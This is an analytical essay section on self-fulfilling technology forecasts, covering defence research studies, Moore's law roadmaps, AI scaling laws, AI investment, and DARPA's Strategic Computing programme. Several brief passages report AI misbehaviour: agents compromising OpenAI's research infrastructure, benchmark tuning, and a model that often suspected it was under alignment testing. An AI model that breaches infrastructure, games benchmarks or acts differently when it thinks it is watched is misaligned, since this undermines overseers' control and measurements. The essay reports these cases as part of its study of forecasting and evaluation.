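Another group of studies worked in the opposite direction, starting from existing equipment and looking for the research that had made it possible. The largest was Project Hindsight. Harold Brown, who had been on the Polaris bomb team and was by then the Pentagon's research director, began it in 1965. According to Hove and Gowen, his staff compared each of twenty weapon systems with the one it replaced and identified 710 research and development "events" that explained the improvement. Most dated from between 1945 and 1963. The staff thought a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many.

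Hindsight's analysts classed about 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Almost all of the science was directed, meaning it was funded with a practical need in mind. Two events, about 0.3% of the total, came from undirected research. The analysts wrote that they had not been able "to demonstrate value for undirected science", though they conceded they had not looked back far enough to judge it.

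The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected research, commissioned a reply to Hindsight. The study, TRACES, appeared in 1968 and followed five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, back through some 340 events over several decades. About 70% of those events came from research with no practical mission, and such research was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation. Each sponsor's study found that the kind of work the sponsor paid for mattered most. Hove and Gowen remark that Hindsight, "perhaps not surprisingly", accomplished what it set out to show.

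The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Hindsight covered about twenty years and TRACES covered a much longer period. Undirected work may provide knowledge that directed work turns into a weapon a generation later. If so, steering would mainly affect the directed work, as it did with Teller's promise to the Navy.

Hindsight can't show that steering worked, though, because its analysts began with successes. The nuclear aircraft also had directed research behind it, but it could not appear among the twenty systems. The analysts also didn't ask whether a forecast had prompted the directed work, which can start from a practical need, such as fixing a broken radar, without any forecast. Project Hindsight Revisited, a later series by Chait, Lyons and colleagues on four Army weapons, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter, also began with systems that had reached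 production.

*Research and Development Contributions to Aviation Progress* (Paulisick, 1972), a joint study by the Pentagon and two civilian agencies, gives a better idea of who paid. Paulisick's team listed 51 major advances in aviation since 1925. The armed forces sponsored about 70% of them and civilian government agencies another 20%. On average, the military first used an advance about three years after its experimental demonstration, and civil aviation about five years after. That fits the idea that military money brings equipment into service sooner, but the team was looking for the military's contributions to civil aviation, and it too counted only advances that had succeeded.

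### Did the forecasts that the military paid for do better?

In Kott and Perconti's study, the 38 statements about information technologies scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 about technologies with physical effects scored 0.65. On the more cautious of their two tests, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time if the groups did not really differ. This looks like the reverse of what we would expect if defence forecasts came true mainly because they steered defence money. Forecasts would then have scored best where the armed forces were the only customer, because the Pentagon could speed up a new gun but had much less control over the market for office computers.

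They grouped the technologies by function and did not record who paid. The table adds a rough judgement of the main customers, based on the statements in each category.

| Category | Statements | Average score | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons for targets in view | 9 | 0.50 | Armed forces |
| Weapons for targets out of view | 12 | 0.75 | Armed forces |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 | Mostly armed forces |
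| Vehicles, aircraft and robots | 19 | 0.66 | Armed forces, using some civilian technology |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 | Armed forces, using civilian electronics |
| Sensors | 14 | 0.95 | Both |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 | Armed forces, relying heavily on civilian computing |

The split between information and physical effects therefore doesn't match the split between civilian and military spending. Jammers and microwave weapons are in the information group, but almost all their buyers are armed forces, and forecasts about them did very well. If cyber and electronic warfare are grouped with the physical technologies, and the mixed category of sensors is left out, the military group averages about 0.70 and command and control 0.81. That halves the gap, and because one group has only 16 statements, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

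The lowest score in the table is also partly a result of how Kott and Perconti compiled the list. The novel put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while the book said no ground vehicle or aircraft would have one. They included both forecasts, along with a similarly conflicting pair about laser weapons, so about two of the nine forecasts in that category were bound to fail.

Even so, none of these groupings shows the advantage for military-only technologies that we would expect if steering were strong. The STAR 21 review doesn't support strong steering either. The Army commissioned that forecast and was also the customer, yet its guns disappointed. Fourteen of Kott and Perconti's statements came from papers of the Army After Next, a 1990s study by Army officers. The statements included a combat vehicle that would move without touching the ground, and a light crewed vehicle that an airframe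 would carry more than 1,500 kilometres. The Army has neither, though it spent billions of dollars on a family of lighter vehicles, Future Combat Systems, before the Pentagon cancelled most of it in 2009.

This is evidence against the view that a military customer can usually make its forecasts come true, but weak evidence against steering in general. New guns and vehicles may be harder to forecast than electronics. If steering raised the score for gun and vehicle forecasts from 0.45 to 0.65, it would still be below the 0.87 for information technology, and the comparison would hide the effect. Most of Kott and Perconti's forecasters also had no budget, so they had little chance to steer development. American defence spending also fell after the Cold War, which left less money for steering.

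The high scores in information technology are better evidence of foresight, though of a limited kind. Kott and Perconti cite Richard Albright's 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, in which about 80% of those about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% in other fields. Albright suggested that the forecasters could already see computing power rising and its cost falling, and only had to extend the trend. Defence planners did not control that trend, although the chip industry may have kept it going partly by believing in Moore's law. But extending a trend was not enough to predict the Web, which STAR 21 missed. Kott and Perconti scored only what forecasters said and did not penalise such omissions, so information technology can look like the easiest field in their study despite being the most embarrassing one in the Army's.

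### What a better study would record

Kott and Perconti think that failures to predict a technology deserve their own study. To tell whether a forecast foresaw a technology or helped bring it about, researchers would also need to know how much funding the predicted technology received, when, and from whom. If a programme ended, they would need to know whether the engineers had failed or Congress had cut the budget. They would have to record what already worked in a laboratory when the forecast was made, how likely independent experts thought the predicted result was, and when other countries achieved it. The same information would make accuracy scores for AI forecasts easier to interpret.

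The Air Force collected some of this for its own purposes. According to Daso, one task it set for the 1995 study was to separate fields where industry would lead from those with no commercial market. A researcher could score the two sets of predictions separately and compare them with spending.

Gordon and Helmer used an even better method in 1964. They asked their weapons panel when each system would be ready under normal funding, and when it would be ready if the government started a crash programme. Later they asked for a single date that allowed for the chance of a crash programme. Suppose the panel had said 1985 for normal funding and 1975 for a crash programme. If the government spent normally and the weapon came in 1985, the panel showed foresight. If the government rushed and the weapon came in 1975, the panel was right about how soon a crash programme could deliver it, and a historian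 could then look for evidence that the forecast had caused the rush. A single forecast of 1975 would look ten years too early in the first case and exactly right in the second.

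## How AI companies' forecasts turn into spending and targets

A forecast about a commercial technology has to persuade many companies, while a weapons forecast needed only one government to act on it. The closest precedent for AI is Moore's law, a prediction that chip makers spent decades trying to keep up with.

### A trend that became a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975, when he was running Intel, which he had co-founded, he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore used this forecast, known as Moore's law, to push his engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel depended on other companies for materials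 and machines and could not keep to the forecast alone, so Moore and his closest colleagues promoted it across the industry.

Making a new generation of chips requires changing many linked steps, and some suppliers must start work years before anyone can use the result. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that these firms cannot fully see what the others are doing, so they need a common target. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the industry's leaders in effect passed because it helped them coordinate.

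In the 1990s American chip makers wrote the target down. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes the process from inside SEMATECH, a consortium of those companies. In 1991 a government-backed workshop asked whether American firms could make chips with features 0.12 micrometres wide by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. People in the industry generally thought the work could go faster but doubted that it would be profitable. The next year Moore chaired a larger workshop, at which about 200 people from companies, universities and government drew up a 15-year roadmap. They set feature sizes, component counts and processing costs for each generation, and divided the cost among manufacturing steps. The table compares both sets of dates with the year Intel began selling chips of each size.

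| Feature size (micrometres) | 1991 workshop | 1992 roadmap | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.12 or 0.13 | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

The 1992 dates continued the historical trend, and Intel beat them by a growing margin. The chips may have come early anyway, or each firm may have assumed that its rivals would meet the published date and tried to finish sooner, which would mean a k above 1 in the engine illustration.

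Decisions are easier to trace to the roadmaps than to most of the weapons forecasts. Spencer and Seidel report that companies used the roadmaps to plan development and the government used them to decide which research to fund. When the 1992 roadmap showed too little investment in design, testing and packaging, SEMATECH's board ordered work on them in 1993. When the industry revised the roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that Moore's law could last another 15 years. But they could not agree on how it would slow down, so the organisers assumed that it would continue.

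Moore came to believe that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in Van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* both call the law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Moore's forecast may not have driven the pace of chip progress, though. He drew his line through several years of real chips, so the trend existed before the forecast. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom Mody cites as the opposing view, thinks the pace comes from the materials themselves and that people can do little to change it. Foreign chip makers kept a similar pace, but they can't serve as a control group, because they had the same expectation and the Americans gave the roadmaps away worldwide.

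The roadmaps' failures are better evidence that believing a forecast can't always make it come true. The 2001 edition, by then an international effort, forecast processors running at more than 6 gigahertz in 2007. Heat prevented this, and most processors that year ran at under 4 gigahertz. The same companies met their plans for smaller components but not for faster clocks. Intel later spent several years longer than planned on one generation of chips, and the industry published its last roadmap of this kind in 2016. The shared schedule probably sped up improvements that were physically possible.

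Moore's law was less useful for business forecasts than its fame suggests, because it predicts only the number of components on a chip. Predicting prices from it requires other assumptions, as the economist Kenneth Flamm pointed out in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004).

### What a scaling law predicts

AI companies have a similar trend line, and it has the same gap. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Its loss measures how badly it does this, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, reported the results of training many models of different sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that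 a model learns in training. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the model's size, its training data or the compute. For compute the curve was

loss = (310,000,000 ÷ C)^0.05,

where C is in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. The formulas for data and model size look the same, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.076. Each one holds only if nothing else is in short supply. A huge model with little text to learn from soon stops improving.

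The exponent for compute is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

A company can still build a business case on such a curve. Suppose a petaflop-day costs $10,000 (an invented figure), and the company has trained three models and wants to train a fourth.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Cost | Loss from the formula |
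|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 2.66 |
| 10 | $100,000 | 2.37 |
| 100 | $1 million | 2.11 |
| 10,000 (proposed) | $100 million | 1.68 |

Suppose also that programmers accept 10% of the code that the $1 million model suggests, and that across the first three models each 0.1 drop in loss raised the acceptance rate by 1.5 percentage points. The new model's loss would be 0.43 lower, so the company would expect programmers to accept about 16.5% of its suggestions. If each extra point brings in $20 million a year, the new model would earn about an extra $130 million a year and repay its training cost within the first year, excluding the cost of running it.

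The directors could approve the money before anyone knew what the model would be able to do, much as the Air Force sized Atlas for a bomb that nobody had built. They would be relying on a forecast of the model's loss and a forecast of paying customers based on that loss. The loss forecast has a good record, but the customer forecast is based here on three small models.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, say that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in this way. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company that several of the 2020 researchers had helped to found, so they had a stake in the argument, but they also gave an example where the trend gave a reason not to spend. In their tests, language models' guesses of people's film ratings improved smoothly with size, but on that trend a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match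 the best specialised system, thousands of times as many as the largest models of the day.

They also showed that OpenAI could not have predicted from the loss curve that GPT-3 would be able to add three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion got 8%, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, got 80%.

OpenAI published GPT-3 a few months after the 2020 paper, and several people worked on both. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the paper. About a year later, companies in China, Israel, South Korea and elsewhere began announcing models of similar size. Ganguli and colleagues think expected revenue and prestige attracted them. These companies had seen both the curve and a working GPT-3, so it is hard to tell which persuaded them.

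### Corrections to the curve

Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. Later researchers corrected the 2020 formula by adding a constant for this minimum, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) lists several teams that did so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, treats the scaling law as an empirical model that holds within a range, because the slope differs between experiments.

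Jordan Hoffmann's team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published the best-known correction in 2022. Their formula adds three terms, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains: the loss of an ideal model, the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the extra loss from limited data. The team put the ideal loss at about 1.7. Under their formula, ten times the compute lowers a model's loss from 2.0 to about 1.9, compared with 1.78 under the 2020 formula.

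Hoffmann's team also found that companies had been dividing their compute badly. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute to make models larger, but Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model outperformed one four times as large that had been trained on less text with about the same compute. For two years, a mistaken formula had led companies to build models too big for their data, as Sakharov's warhead estimate had led Korolev to build an oversized rocket.

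Since 2024, companies have also spent heavily on training models by trial and error and on letting them reason longer before answering, neither of which the 2020 formula covers. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that further progress depends on repeated gains in chip and software efficiency, and that AI has no agreed pace for these gains that is as clear as Moore's law. AI companies compete to buy compute but have no common roadmap.

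The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that scaling laws have informed major investment decisions. It also notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, which suggests that the improvement was not worth its cost.

### From investors to data centres

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes AI investment as a loop. People expect AI to be productive, so they value AI companies highly and pay for data centres, which affect what the next models can do. Anthropic's finances show most of this loop.

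On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, the company has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. It has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all $131 billion on compute, about five-sixths of the bill would have to come from new investors or future revenue.

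The filing also contains a capability forecast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Investors who buy the shares are partly paying for that forecast.

Some of the investors also sell the compute. According to Inter Capital, an investment firm, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $25 billion in new equity investment in April 2026, $20 billion of it conditional on milestones. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service over ten years. Amazon can cite that commitment when it asks its shareholders to accept the cost of new data centres. The deal also has a simple commercial explanation, since Amazon wants to sell its own AI chips and Anthropic needs many of them.

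Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion in January to $220 billion in July. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and nearly as much as in the whole of 2024. Their combined plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. These totals include Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, but data centres account for most of the growth.

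Money could not hurry everything. In October Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Data centres take a year or more to build, so companies decide on them before they know how much demand there will be. To estimate how much growth investors were assuming, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation made sense if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and 40% to 50% of that remained after the direct costs of providing the service.

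### OpenAI's two dates

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a livestream that the company was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). These dates were both forecasts and plans, because Altman was predicting what his own staff would build with a budget he largely controlled.

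The first date seems to have affected how OpenAI worked. In March 2026, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the company had refocused its entire research operation on the goal.

OpenAI met its target for an AI research intern. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

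How much this achievement means depends on the definition. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the grade. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the 3.1 figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still choose the research priorities, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In March, AI Productivity had described a system that would run experiments on its own and make small discoveries, which is much more than the September definition requires.

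A company that turns its forecast into a target can meet it by working harder or by settling for an easier definition, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it did. The C-5A and Polaris posed the same problem, since their dates depended on what the services counted as ready. OpenAI could make its 2028 goal much easier to judge by publishing a test for an "automated AI researcher" now.

The company slowed some of its work over safety and security concerns, despite its target date. In July it found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted its new Astra models because they might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, Astra's share of the computing in this kind of work fell by 59%, but researchers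 moved other models onto the freed machines and made up about 85% of the drop. A company that has paid for compute will use it, so slowing one project may do little to slow the rest.

### Task lengths and test scores

OpenAI expresses its goal in human working time, a unit that METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had made popular. METR timed skilled people on software tasks that took from a few seconds to several hours, then gave the tasks to AI models. It estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more like every four months recently.

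The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. Three doublings would bring it to eight hours, a full working day. That would have happened around the end of 2026 at the slower rate and in early 2026 at the faster rate. The best models passed eight hours in early 2026.

METR measures models after developers have built them, so only the extension of its trend line into the future is a forecast. METR's researchers suggested that within five years AI might do many software tasks that take people a month. A manager who believes this has a reason to invest now in agents that work for a long time, and a developer has a reason to train models on long tasks. If they do, the trend continues partly because people expect it to. But nobody seems to have traced a particular budget to METR's trend line, and developers wanted agents that could do long jobs anyway, because customers will pay for them.

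METR's estimates are also rough. A model that succeeds half the time is not yet reliable, METR had few very long tasks, and its tasks have clear right answers, unlike much real work.

Developers can aim more directly at scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that companies can tune models to particular benchmarks or publish only their best results. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 model's high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had tuned the version on the site for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked much lower.

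Forecasts about AI benchmarks can fulfil themselves in a way that weapons forecasts mostly could not. Suppose someone predicts that a model will score 90% on a mathematics test within a year. A developer can make that true by building a model that is better at mathematics, or by training a model on questions much like those in the test. The second model would reach the score without having the ability that the forecaster had in mind. Chip makers had much less room to do this, because meeting a forecast of twice as many components meant making a chip that had them. The best check is to test models on new questions that developers have never seen, and a forecast about a benchmark is more useful if it specifies such questions.

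### Is it the forecasts or the revenue?

Forecasts may matter less than this account suggests. Investors can see working products and paying customers, and they might have spent just as much without any published forecasts. Recent company results support this view. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in cloud computing at both companies, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same combination of high demand and enormous spending at Amazon. Anthropic's quarterly revenue now exceeds its compute spending, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

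OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-4.5 supports the same conclusion, since the model had met its technical forecast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues more generally that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense.

But revenue explains spending better in some periods than in others. In 2020 language models earned very little, so a company that spent several million dollars training one was acting on a forecast or out of scientific curiosity. By 2024 OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion, and the Centre for Future Generations cites estimates of GPT-4's training cost that range from $41 million to somewhat over $100 million. Investors by then had seen a model earn far more than it cost to train, although OpenAI was still losing money because it was spending on the next models.

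By 2026 sales could pay for much of the compute in use, but not for everything that companies had ordered. Investors use present sales to forecast the revenue that will pay for data centres in the 2030s. This makes the forecast more reasonable, but present sales are an imperfect guide. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a survey by WalkMe, a company that sells software to help staff use new tools, in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the job by hand. Another 33% had not used AI at all.

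Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its largest commitments last for years. But Inter Capital reports that one of these commitments, a contract with SpaceX worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, allows either side to leave with 90 days' notice. The more contracts have such clauses, the sooner a company can stop paying for compute it bought based on a wrong forecast.

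## How AI forecasts reach government policy and purchasing

AI companies can act on a forecast with their own or their investors' money. Government officials need a budget, a regulation or a treaty to do so, and usually have to persuade people who know less about the technology. American officials faced this problem with AI in the 1980s, and two historians later reconstructed what happened.

### Strategic Computing

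DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-shot research, set out a ten-year plan for "machine intelligence" in *Strategic Computing* (1983). The plan had one application for each service. The Army would get a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for combat pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle.

Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes how the plan got its dates. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted money for general research and distrusted promises to build particular machines. His boss, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for products with deadlines. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had a colleague rewrite the plan around the three applications. Kahn then agreed to supply time lines, on condition that the plan named no author. He asked experts, mostly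 researchers in DARPA's own circle, where their fields might be in five or ten years "with appropriate funding". The milestones were therefore forecasts conditional on funding, and many of the forecasters would receive that funding.

The plan was also normative, since DARPA worked back from each machine to the computing it would need. The vehicle was to cover 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system, a program built from specialists' if-then rules, with 6,500 rules and the speed to apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times the speed of the most powerful conventional computers. All the computing hardware had to fit in 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

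Concern about Japan helped DARPA sell its plan. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers designed for AI. Roland and Shiman write that many members of Congress found this more alarming than the Soviet Union, and that computer scientists used it to get more money. Britain started its own programme, Alvey, in response to the Japanese project. President Reagan was also raising defence spending, so DARPA might have got some of the money anyway.

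DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the programme between 1983 and 1993.

| Project | Aim in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle | 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | 20 km/h on a test road in 1987; cancelled in 1988 |
| Pilot's assistant | Real-time help in the cockpit | Simulator demonstrations in 1988 and 1989; never entered service |
| Naval battle management | Forecast enemy moves, compare options and draft plans | Two planning systems that the Navy used |
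| Speech recognition | 10,000 words in an office, 500 in a noisy place | Met or exceeded its goals, by Roland and Shiman's account |

The vehicle failed although it passed nearly all its public tests. In May 1985 it drove itself along a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes. In November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour, above the required 10, and steered around plastic rubbish bins. But Martin Marietta, the contractor, had little time for anything except the next demonstration. Its engineers used a program that assumed the road was perfectly flat, and an obstacle-avoidance program that worked on roads but not in a car park. Sunlight glinting off pebbles in the tarmac could confuse the vehicle. The day after the 1987 demonstration, a review panel met at the test site, and one member complained that the company was shopping for techniques to get it through demonstrations. DARPA dropped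 the milestones and cancelled the vehicle the following April. Companies that tune their AI models to benchmarks also risk passing tests without building systems that work well outside them.

The spending did produce progress. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the vehicle with the next major advance in driving outdoors without a human. Carnegie Mellon University, which worked on vision for the programme, went on to build vehicles that reached 62 miles an hour on a motorway. One of them used neural networks, which the programme had discounted and left unfunded. Neural networks are the technique behind today's AI, and in the end they did better than the expert systems that DARPA had built its plan around.

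The pilot's assistant had a more interested customer in the Air Force, which largely ran the project, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*. The two main contractors paid half the cost because they hoped to win a large fighter contract. In March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and replanned a mission in a simulator, taking 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. The planners had expected this and were counting on faster computers, which did arrive. But the project ended in about 1991, before the system was ready for combat aircraft.

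The battle management work went best. The staff of the Pacific Fleet used the test version in their daily work and told DARPA what to fix. Software added later for planning military transport helped in the 1991 Gulf War, and its admirers say that this alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed "for want of connection". The applications started at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible, so engineers built them with existing technology. DARPA then moved towards faster parallel computers, where it was making progress, and stopped talking about machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman compare the programme with Atlas and Polaris, because in each case the elaborate plan helped sell the programme but had little to do with its daily work. They still think the DARPA programme probably spent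 its money as well as most government research programmes. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its support, and they never got all the records they wanted.

The forecast got DARPA a billion dollars, but machine intelligence did not arrive by 1993. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 may have hurt, but Japan also spent heavily on the same goal and its project failed commercially, which suggests that more American money would not have been enough. When von Neumann forecast the Atlas warhead, he could rely on recent hydrogen bomb tests, but nobody in 1983 had evidence that good about computer vision.

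### Forecasts sent to Washington

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at nearly all mental work, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He extrapolated from two trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better methods were getting about threefold more out of the same computing power each year, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. He compared the four-year jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a bright secondary-school pupil, and expected another jump of that size by 2027.

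Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" proposed policy as well as forecasting AI progress. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets as closely as weapons laboratories do, and to build their data centres in America rather than in Middle Eastern dictatorships. He predicted that the US government would run an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He had also started an investment firm that would profit if he was right about AI.

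Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, recommended Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" online in September 2024, so it reached people close to power. Decisions that came from it are much harder to find. In May 2025 the Trump administration backed a huge AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, which was close to the opposite of what Aschenbrenner had asked for.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with the Pentagon making it a priority, according to MeriTalk. It also called for multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon.

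The commission based its recommendation more on a claim about China than on a forecast of AI. It wrote that the United States and China were "neck and neck", as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports. That sentence referred to important technologies in general, with each country ahead in some. Critics replied that the commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese state project to build AGI.

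Congress has not created the programme. In November 2025 President Trump started the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission is not meant to win a race to AGI. The private spending described in the last section has made the proposal look less necessary, because companies are already buying the chips and data centres it would have paid for.

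### What Anthropic asked for and got

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) responded to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. It expected that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. Anthropic was less cautious on its website, where it wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It also opened the submission by stating without qualification that powerful AI will be built during this administration.

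Some of its requests were for safeguards, and some would have created business for the company. The table compares the main requests with what the administration later did.

| Request | What followed |
|---|---|
| Keep the government's AI Safety Institute and test models for national security risks | Renamed in June 2025; kept the testing work |
| Stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip | Restricted in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
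| Let fewer advanced chips go abroad without review | Dropped the whole rule in May 2025 |
| Share intelligence about threats with AI companies | Included in the Action Plan |
| Build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, but no such target |
| Give nearly every federal worker an AI assistant | Wider federal use, with several companies charging agencies a token $1 |

Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but that it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. The company had a reason to present itself as influential. Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, six weeks before Anthropic sent its submission, and the White House received more than 10,000 responses, some of which asked for much the same things. The administration mostly adopted the requests that suited its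 existing policy of building quickly and dropped the ones that would have cost American chip makers sales. The Action Plan gives no date for powerful AI, so officials could have made every recommendation without believing Anthropic's forecast.

### Governments' own forecasts

Governments have been reluctant to give dates of their own. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs for a group of governments. The report treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials risk acting on a mistake if they move early and acting too late if they wait for proof. It does not recommend particular policies.

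The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development took a similar approach in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), which gives four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These fairly summarise expert disagreement, but they give a finance ministry little help in deciding how many data centres to plan for. A forecast that covers every outcome is also unlikely to influence anyone's decisions, and some people may prefer it for that reason.

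Britain's AI Security Institute mostly measures what models can do now. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. As with METR's trend line, this becomes a forecast only when someone extends the trend into the future. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, officials can't be sure what they have measured.

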